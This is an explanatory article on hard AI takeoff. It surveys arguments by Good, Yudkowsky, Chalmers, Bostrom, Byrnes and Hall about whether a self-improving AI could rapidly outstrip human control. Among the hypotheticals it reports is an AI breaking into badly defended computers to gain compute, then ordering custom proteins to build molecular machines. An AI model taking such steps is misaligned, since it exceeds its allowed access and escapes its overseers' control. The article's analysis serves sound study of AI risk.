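# Hard AI takeoff and the objection that it takes a superintelligence to build one

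## What a hard takeoff is and how the argument began

A hard takeoff, also called FOOM, is a hypothetical scenario in which an artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, weeks or months. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades. In the usual version of a hard takeoff, the AI makes itself or a successor better at AI research, the improved system finds further improvements, and the cycle soon runs faster than people can follow.

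The speed matters because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct mistakes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, lists several dangers of AI building AI. Bigger jumps from one model to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A lead of a few months over a rival would turn into a much larger lead in ability. A single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt every system that came after it.

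### Good's argument of 1965

The worry is about as old as the computer. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes a remark of 1951 by the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Turing did not spell out a mechanism. I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, did. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mainly about neural networks and the physical basis of memory and meaning, and he fitted the argument into a single paragraph. It runs as follows:

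1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

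The third step does not follow from the first two alone. A machine that surpasses people at design can produce better designs than they can, but not necessarily a machine better than itself. If people designed the machine and it was the best they could do, a better designer should be able to improve on it. The step would fail if the builders had hit on an exceptionally good design by luck, or if no better machine were possible.

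The fourth step needs repetition. As Forethought points out, Good left implicit that the process can repeat, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. Repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. To rule out such a plateau, an advocate needs something like the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which appears in the collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good did not argue for any such thesis or say how long the explosion would last.

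### What the argument leaves out

Good started by assuming a machine already better than every human at every kind of intellectual work, including designing machines. He argued that if such a machine exists, better ones will follow. This argument does not cover how to build the first one, and Good openly offered "no blueprint" for it. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably as a very large artificial neural network taught much as a child is, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century.

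Good made one remark about the gap between human ability and ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this guess about how ability grows with spending.

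In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) used evolution to judge how hard the first machine would be to build. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years went by in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point Good expected progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

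In the 1962 version, the explosion starts from a machine with the talents of an exceptional person, while in the 1965 version it starts from one far above any person. This difference matters for everything that came after. In both versions, people bring the machine to that starting level without its help, by understanding more and by paying for bigger hardware.

The argument leaves open how capable an AI must be before it can take over the work of improving AI. If it can do so at or below human level, self-improvement might explain how superhuman AI comes about. If it must already be superhuman, people have to build the first superhuman AI by ordinary research before the explosion can begin.

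### The terms in use today

Different people have used these terms with overlapping meanings that have sometimes changed over time, according to the introductory site AISafety.info. The following senses are common and distinguish the different claims.

Human-level AI is about as good as a typical skilled person at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of it, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. The gap between the two is large enough that a system could match the world's best AI researchers, and so be well above human level, without being a superintelligence.

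Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which is then better at helping to build the next one. The word "self" is a little misleading, since the AI can build a separate successor instead of changing itself. Forethought uses the term whether people do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the loop fizzles out or explodes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of the FOOM scenario, used a narrower definition in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), where he described an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks. A company whose engineers use an AI assistant to write code for their next model meets Forethought's definition but not Yudkowsky's. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may only be using different definitions.

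A seed AI is a hypothetical first system able to start recursive self-improvement by redesigning itself. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong, any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself, but a seed AI's designers would make self-improvement its main way of gaining intelligence. The entry lists neural networks among the architectures that would have more difficulty improving themselves. That claim now looks awkward because the leading AI systems are all neural networks, and nobody designed them as seed AIs.

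An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps getting faster and leaves human ability far behind. The phrase is Good's, but later authors have moved the explosion's starting point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. That starting point fits Good's 1962 essay better than his 1965 paper. Placing the start there is also a substantive claim, because people could plausibly reach human-level AI without help from a superintelligence.

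An intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff are different things, although people often use the terms interchangeably. AISafety.info illustrates the difference with two examples. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce leaps in ability large enough for a hard takeoff before recursive self-improvement gets going.

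### FOOM, and three questions it runs together

The word FOOM became attached to the idea in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the idea in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Most people take the word as a sound effect for something that expands all at once. Its origin is less clear. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* traced it back as far as a Hanson post from 19 November 2008, but was not sure whether Yudkowsky had invented it.

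On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as a "fast, local increase in capability" that he expected AI to go through at some point. By fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around, and could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. According to Yudkowsky, most critics disputed "fast", while Hanson disputed "local". Speed and locality are separate questions, and a third is how capable a system has to be before a takeoff can start.

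A hard takeoff lasts hours to months and a soft one years or decades, usually measured from the arrival of human-level AI. Changing the starting point can change the length considerably. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, summarises Yudkowsky's scenario as taking anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. A forecaster who measures from the first useful AI research assistant will get a much longer takeoff than one who measures from the first system that needs no help, even if they expect the same events.

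The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from whether it is local, meaning that one project leaves all the others behind. Progress could be very fast everywhere at once if ideas leak and companies buy from one another, or it could be slow and still belong to a single laboratory that keeps its lead for years. To test the idea of a local takeoff, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses a set of tools to improve those same tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help to make better computer tools, but his team came nowhere near taking over an industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early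 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team. The case is much better evidence about whether a lead lasts than about how fast AI as a whole might improve, and Hanson himself expected very fast change eventually.

The remaining question concerns the starting threshold, which is the lowest level of ability at which a system, or a group of systems, can keep improving AI without people. Both sides in 2008 accepted that there is one. Yudkowsky thought that a weak AI left to improve itself would get almost nowhere, and that people would have to keep improving it until it could continue alone. The height of the threshold affects how much warning people get. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* commented that if the explosion has to wait until an AI is smart enough to rewrite an AI textbook, the world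 might have years or decades of notice.

The level of capability an AI needs before it can improve itself does not determine how fast the takeoff is. Progress could be slow while people do the work and sudden once a high threshold is passed, or self-improvement could start at a low threshold and proceed slowly. An objection about where the process starts therefore does not address how long it lasts, and much of the argument since 2008 has confused the two.

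This was speculation when Good wrote, but it is a practical question in 2026 because AI companies now give much of the work of building AI to AI. The AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

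Writers have taken four main positions on how a takeoff could begin. Yudkowsky argues that a single system, once it can redesign its own thinking, will probably make most of the rise to superintelligence suddenly and on its own. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall objects that a system able to do this would already have to be superintelligent, so the scenario assumes what it sets out to explain. A third view is that people and ordinary AI tools take the first steps together, and AI's share of the work grows gradually, with no sharp moment at which a machine takes over. A fourth is that no single system has to be superhuman, because very many human-level AI researchers running at the same time could start a takeoff together.

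## The case for a sudden takeoff by a single system

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff by a single system starts from a general account of progress in his posts of late 2008. He described evolution, human engineering and AI as forms of optimization, which he treated as a search through a huge range of possible designs for the few that work well. The speed of a search depends on its slope, its resources and its efficiency. The slope is steep if many good improvements lie close to the current design. Resources include computing power, data and the number of trials the searcher can run. Efficiency is how well the searcher uses those resources, which depends on the quality of its own design.

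The design of the human brain has hardly changed in recorded history. People have gained knowledge and tools, and their population has grown, but nobody could rewrite the way neurons process information. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would become more efficient and so find the next improvement sooner. Yudkowsky considered this feedback the sharpest break with the past and the most important of several reasons to expect a hard takeoff.

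### Why he expects a stall or an explosion

Yudkowsky expressed the feedback as a change of equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 post. Suppose researchers of fixed ability bring an AI to level y = F(t) after working for a time t. If the AI does the research itself, its level determines how fast it improves, and the equation becomes dy/dt = F(y). Interest on a bond works the same way. An investor who sets the interest aside collects a total of y = mt, while one who reinvests it earns compound interest, dy/dt = my, which grows as e^(mt).

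The effect depends on the shape of F. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades while human engineers designed them. With that curve, the new equation becomes dy/dt = e^y, whose solution starting from y = 0 reaches infinity at t = 1. Yudkowsky did not expect anything infinite, but he thought it would be odd if the pace stayed the same once the improving computers were doing the research. By contrast, a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, gains only once from improving itself. A compiler that makes programs run faster can process its own code to become faster, but it still produces the same instructions, so a second pass gains nothing.

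Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or "go FOOM", because progress at a pace people can follow would require returns that diminish at just the right rate. One reader objected that the growth rate, m, can take any value, with no dividing line between slow and fast. That is true of the equation. If m is 0.05 a year, the AI doubles in ability every fourteen years, and if m is 50, every five days. Yudkowsky replied that people can follow only a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would probably turn out much slower or much faster. This assumes that nothing ties the AI's speed to human speed. While people still do most of the work of improving an AI, it progresses at roughly their pace, so a gradual approach to human level would not require a coincidence.

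Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the choice with a number from nuclear physics. In the first man-made chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to k = 1.0006 further neutrons. The reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of by-products, and without them it would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times as fast with the same return per round, because the rounds would have been shorter.

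A hard takeoff needs a k well above 1 and short rounds. The AI must be able to improve a lot by rewriting its software or renting more computers, which takes hours or days, without waiting for new chip factories, which take years. A k slightly above 1 would produce growth more like the world economy's, and with a k below 1, self-improvement would taper off. Yudkowsky's evidence that an AI's k would be high came from sudden jumps in the history of intelligence, not from the reactor.

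### Where a sudden jump could come from

His November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* covers three of these sources. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, relays short definitions of them. In a cascade, one development makes others possible. Yudkowsky guessed that our ancestors' skill at modelling other minds improved their ability to model their own, which led to further abilities. In a cycle, completing a process causes more of the same process, as in a chain reaction. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many other problems easier. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of possible moves, while its human opponent, Garry Kasparov, relied on patterns that let him ignore most of them.

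A hardware overhang, which is spare computing power that a new program can use at once, could also make a takeoff sudden. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then rents far more computers, or breaks into badly defended ones. He suggested that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and probably to less, because each improvement would now run on 10,000 times as much hardware and speed up the search for the next. An AI that was barely improving could therefore reach self-sustaining improvement without any change in its basic design.

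The size of the overhang depends on how developers reach human-level AI. In an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, one participant asked why a human-level AI would not already be using all the cheap hardware it could. If extra computers help, a company will probably have bought them while the AI was still weaker. This is a good objection for an AI that grows out of today's largest systems, which already fill very large data centres. It is weaker for an unexpected algorithm that needs far less computing power, because those data centres would then be the overhang.

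The jump Yudkowsky was most willing to predict would come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. An AI that can only tune its own code is limited by the ideas behind that code. To find better ideas, it would have to understand the field well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. He expected this ability to appear around when the AI's design approached the depth of the human mind. So in the 2008 version of the argument, the system has roughly human ability at AI research when the main takeoff begins. Human programmers bring it to that level, perhaps with some help from earlier, weaker self-improvement.

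By 2013 he was giving a wide range for the starting threshold. The upper end was an AI equivalent of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, that could think faster and along more lines at once than earlier AI designers. He reasoned that if such an AI could not design something better than itself, people could not either. The lower end was something more than an improved compiler. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI might therefore succeed by being cleverer than natural selection while trying many more designs than human researchers can.

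Yudkowsky guessed that the true threshold lay in the middle, though he said this guess came mostly from ignorance. He also allowed that a weak AI might be about as good at improving itself as a mouse would be at redesigning mice. In that case, people would have to keep improving the AI until it could compete with human computer scientists. How much work the builders would have to do depends on which possibility is correct, and he did not establish that.

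In his typical scenario, a project reaches the threshold through a breakthrough, a lucky combination of self-modifying programs, or a very large purchase of computing power. The AI then improves itself for anywhere from seconds to years. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by e-mail, and uses them to build molecular machines and much faster computers. Working out how proteins fold has since lost its value as a milestone. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a specialised program from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes. It did not have general intelligence, and no such machines followed.

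### What the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and human brains still look much like chimpanzee brains, though they are about four times the size. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have no technology beyond simple tools. If a modest change in brains made that much difference, a modest improvement on the human design might do so again. In 2008 he said the comparison was only slight evidence of a threshold in general intelligence, because a few million years leave time for many separate changes.

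His 2013 argument draws on human evolution. If intelligence becomes much harder to improve as it rises, each step towards modern humans should have taken much longer than the one before. The fossil record shows no sign of that. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

The evolutionary growth of the human brain is further evidence. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, evolution would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made a bigger brain more useful. Economists describe a similar effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

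Stronger natural selection could have hidden a rise in difficulty, but the mathematics of evolution limits how large a rise it could hide. In a population of N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole species, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs about 875 generations. If the advantage falls a hundredfold, the chance drops to 0.06% and the time rises to about 87,500 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, so evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each mutation had fallen that far.

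This is fairly good evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level. It is weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself, because natural selection acted on brains from outside, and no ape had to understand its own brain for the next generation's to be better. The record therefore shows that small design changes can produce large gains, but not that a mind at a given level can find them. Yudkowsky also noted that competition for mates may have favored small differences in cleverness out of proportion to their usefulness, which would make the returns look better than they were.

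A more direct reply is that human success rests on accumulated culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that without the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations, individual humans are not much more generally intelligent than apes. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. On this account, the major change came when our ancestors became able to pass on more knowledge than each generation lost. That can happen only once, so a mind somewhat better than ours need not gain a comparable advantage.

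Yudkowsky described this reply and gave several answers to it. He argued that language and writing depend on a particular kind of brain, and he doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also doubted that people are close to the limit of what sharing knowledge can do, since AIs could copy a skill exactly and run thousands of copies of their best researcher. The printing press seemed to bring larger gains than writing had, although writing had already crossed the supposed threshold.

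The reply does show that the jump in brains was smaller than human achievements suggest. People with brains like ours lived for most of their history without farming or writing, so the progress from stone tools to the Moon landing reflects culture much more than any difference between brains. But some change in the brain was needed before culture could build up. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and tried to teach them language, and the animals did not acquire anything like a child's grammar.

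A fairly small change in design could still take AI across a threshold, if there is one. But current AI systems already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have had much of the benefit of inherited culture and cannot gain it again. The comparison with humans also fits poorly with a single system acting alone, because if culture explains most of human success, the gains came from very large numbers of people learning from one another over thousands of years.

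### Chalmers's argument by induction

A version of the argument that does not depend on evolution comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He wrote "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued first that there will be human-level AI, and that people will soon afterwards extend it to AI+. The step from AI+ to superintelligence uses mathematical induction, which shows that something holds at every stage by showing that each stage leads to the next:

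1. If there is AI+, there is a first one, AI₁. It is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ.
2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something prevents it from using its abilities.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be superintelligence, unless something prevents it.

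Disasters, a deliberate ban and a lack of interest in building better machines are among the things that might prevent a takeoff. Apart from these, the argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which rests on the proportionality thesis that design ability always rises in proportion to intelligence. AI₁ is δ more intelligent than AI₀, so by this thesis it can design something δ better than the best that AI₀ could design. If AI₁ was the best that AI₀ could design, the result is AI₂.

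The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on this thesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) later argued that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences both depend on implausible assumptions about growth.

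The argument works even if the thesis does not hold forever. If each AI is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. But the induction does not specify how long each step takes. The 49 steps would take less than a year at one step a week, or about half a century at one step a year. Chalmers thought that faster hardware would make the later steps quick, but he committed himself only to "within decades". His argument therefore supports an intelligence explosion much better than a hard takeoff.

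This version also explains where the initial ability comes from. People first build human-level AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. They then improve the method to build AI₁, which is already more intelligent than any human. Machine learning probably qualifies as extendible, since its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Having children does not, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software does not either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original.

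Chalmers added that the chain could in principle start below human level, with a weak system that was good at improving itself, though he did not think it obvious that any such system would exist. He also showed that the argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and not only for general intelligence. However, an explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities rise with it.

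### Bostrom's formula and the crossover point

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplies the clock that Chalmers's induction lacks. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once an AI reached human level, first because its success would attract money and researchers, and then because the AI would do more of the work itself. The crossover is the point after which the AI's own work produces most of the improvement.

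To illustrate the effect of the crossover, suppose human-level AI has an intelligence of 1, people contribute 10 units of effort a year, and the AI contributes as many units a year as its level of intelligence. With a recalcitrance of 10, intelligence initially rises at (10 + 1)/10 = 1.1 levels a year. The crossover comes at level 10, where the AI contributes as much as people do. The times below follow from the formula if recalcitrance stays constant.

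| Recalcitrance | From level 1 to the crossover | From level 1 to level 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 0.1 | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |

The same feedback gives a soft takeoff in the first row and a hard one in the last. Passing the crossover changes who does the work, but the speed of progress still depends on how hard that work is. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, progress slows after the crossover. A case for a hard takeoff therefore needs reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or effort that grows much faster than in this example.

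Bostrom gave several reasons why a takeoff could be sudden. A project might have everything it needs except one last insight. It might be able to buy many times more hardware, or its AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. He concluded that a takeoff would likely last between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades. In his account, the takeoff starts from human-level ability, which human research produces.

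*Superintelligence 6* argues that this case is weak. Many other projects might also lack only one insight, yet a single late discovery rarely transforms a technology on a large scale. An AI would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, as today's language models have. The remaining argument is the growth in effort, and the summary's example of Google shows how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would come only very slightly sooner.

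A project can also get improvements from others, which affects whether one system would pull ahead. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a post that extends Bostrom's model, considers an AI that can divide its effort between improving itself and trading. If the AI puts most of its effort into improvements that only it can use, the result resembles recursive self-improvement by a single system.

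Yudkowsky expected roughly this kind of sudden takeoff by a single system. Our ancestors moved further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to other species, whereas poorer countries can catch up by importing knowledge. He thought AI designs might differ too much to share improvements easily, and that leading projects would keep their methods secret. Even without these barriers, very high returns would produce a single winner. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would have time to make the same discovery. Hanson expected sharing and trade to prevent this, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat toward that view.

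### A sudden takeoff from a new kind of algorithm

The most developed recent version of this case, Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), does not rely on self-improvement. It defends the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group with a few computers builds a superintelligence that takes the world by surprise. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, expects it to come from an undiscovered algorithm, which he calls the "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and not from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In his view, these models get most of their power from imitating human writing, and companies make up for their weaknesses with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

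His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. With this one design, people have learned to farm, program computers and build rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah needed. A person can learn a new trade without anyone redesigning their brain. An AI with the same kind of learning algorithm would not need a research project for each new skill.

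Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind from scratch might take a single gaming graphics chip, which would be less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Once the new approach does something impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, spread over zero to two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models automate AI research, allows for millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes presents his figures as guesses, and thinks the algorithm will probably be discovered in 5 to 25 years.

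In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) would be very low all the way from unimpressive to superintelligent, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a sudden takeoff. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its designers had to work hard to get it to the level of a skilled human, but little extra work took it far beyond. A human-level AI could likewise improve through more artificial neurons, higher speed and many cooperating copies. It might also help with AI research, but Byrnes thinks this would only shorten an already short period. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI research ability, because an AI good enough at such research would already have the general competence that needs explaining.

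In this version, the system doesn't need to be able to improve AI at the start. Its ability comes from an algorithm that human researchers discover and the training that follows. This removes the need for a superhuman designer, but the argument then depends on the claim that one discovery supplies nearly everything that is missing.

In a long comment under the essay, one reader disputes that claim, arguing that the main ideas behind language models would fit into a guide of about 30 pages, yet took years of work to reach their present strength. The commenter adds that a new algorithm would probably be inefficient at first. Some company would then run it on a very large cluster, and might combine it with language models, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires some obstacle that keeps the new AI below superintelligence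 through hundreds of person-years of work while still allowing it to do impressive things, and he cannot think of one. The commenter suggests inefficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap would take time.

The evidence from board games is mixed. An earlier program of the same family, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to beyond the best in roughly 25 hours of a single training run. The commenter estimates, however, that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power if developers chose the best design for each computing budget. The field also took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. A single training run can therefore cross the human range quickly even when the research behind it took years.

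Byrnes's low opinion of language models has become harder to defend since he wrote. He expected them to remain research aids like search engines and programming tools, but by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic published. Superintelligence might still come from a new learning algorithm, but existing AI could do much of the work of finding that algorithm. Byrnes considers this unlikely and says it would hardly change his view, because the danger he describes begins after the discovery.

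## The objection that the first step already needs a superintelligence

J. Storrs Hall made the best-known case that hard-takeoff scenarios are circular. He presented it at AGI-08, a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, and restated it in February 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. Many stories of an overnight takeoff, he wrote, "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". "Hyperhuman" is the top of a scale of AI ability in Hall's *Kinds of Minds* and means roughly the same as superintelligence. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) called the problem a kind of "Catch 22".

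Hall made the remark in passing, in the middle of an economic argument, and did not set it out in steps. A fuller version runs as follows:

1. In a hard takeoff by a single system, an AI of roughly human ability raises itself to superintelligence within months, mostly by its own work.
2. Large improvements to an AI need new ideas about its overall design, and having such ideas takes the full range of human mental abilities.
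3. An AI of human ability therefore improves AI about as fast as one human researcher does.
4. Tens of thousands of human researchers, working together, need years to make large improvements.
5. So a single AI can make them within months only if it is already far better than people at AI design and, given step 2, at nearly everything else.
6. Such an AI is a superintelligence, which is what the takeoff was supposed to produce.

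This objection may refer to any of three claims. The logical version is that the argument for a takeoff assumes its own conclusion. The threshold version is that self-improvement stalls below some level of ability, which might be above human level. The rate version is that a human-level AI could improve itself, but would add almost nothing to the work of a large research community. Steps 3 to 5 show that Hall relied mainly on the rate version, although the word "circular" suggests the logical one.

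Hall had two reasons for step 2. First, programmers quickly turn any advance in automatic programming into tools for themselves, so if programming were easy for AI, such tools would already have made them drastically more productive. As of 2009, they had not. Second, he thought the hardest part of programming was working out the overall design, because a better program usually does something slightly different from the old one. The first reason is much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. The second is still serious, since writing code to a plan is a different job from choosing the plan.

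### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Good's 1965 argument is conditional and leaves the building of the first machine to people. Its premises therefore do not already contain its conclusion, so it is not circular. Similarly, someone can claim that a lit match will set dry grass on fire without explaining who lit the match.

Later advocates, including Yudkowsky and Chalmers, also assume that people build the system that starts the process. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, thought the feedback loop might begin once an AI became better at AI design than the programmers who had built it. Her scenario depends on human effort being enough to produce such an AI. None of these writers assumes a superintelligence at the start. Hall's complaint applies to less careful accounts, in which a modest program makes itself brilliant overnight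 by rewriting its own code, without any explanation of how it became so good at programming.

Salamon's condition also concerns only one skill. An AI could be better than its builders at designing AI while knowing much less than they do about law or medicine, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster and do nothing else. Such an AI would start out superhuman in one field, and the takeoff would still have to produce its other superhuman abilities. Step 2 is false if this is possible. Part of the dispute is therefore about how far skill at AI research can develop separately from general ability, which logic alone cannot settle.

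A bolder logical claim is that no mind can design one smarter than itself, and Yampolskiy sketched a proof of it. Suppose that a program R cannot solve problems of a certain difficulty, but it rewrites its own code and the new version solves one. The rewriting was part of R's way of solving the problem, so R could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, the argument is that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one.

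This proof works only if everything a program could become counts as something it can do now. By that standard, a newborn can already do physics, and the engineers who built Deep Blue were "already as capable" as their machine, even though they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. An AI could be "already as capable" as a superintelligence in this sense and still need years of work before it could do what a superintelligence can do.

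Yampolskiy also mentions an argument that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of a program's shortest complete description. Algorithmic complexity has little to do with ability. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had a much simpler design than its predecessor AlphaGo and played better.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a related doubt in his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion assumes that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350, and he saw no reason to believe that intelligence works this way. An online reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, proposes smaller steps, since going from 300 to 301 sounds easier and fifty such steps cover the same distance. But smaller steps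 help only if each is possible and the later ones are not much harder than the first. This condition is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

Chiang was also sceptical that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how the mind works. According to the online reply, compute is such a knob. Neural networks become more capable when developers train them with more of it, although nobody fully understands the result. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that improving a mind requires understanding it. It is weaker support for self-improvement, because people can buy more computers as easily as an AI can. Yampolskiy does not count such purchases as recursive self-improvement, since extra memory does not make a system better at improving itself. The system would have to engineer a faster type of memory to qualify.

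### Whether weak systems stall

The idea of a minimum starting level is much older than Hall's objection. In the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) studied machines that build other machines. He argued, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that machines below a "critical size" can build only machines worse than themselves, so successive generations degenerate. Above that size, they can build more complex and capable machines, and the process can become explosive.

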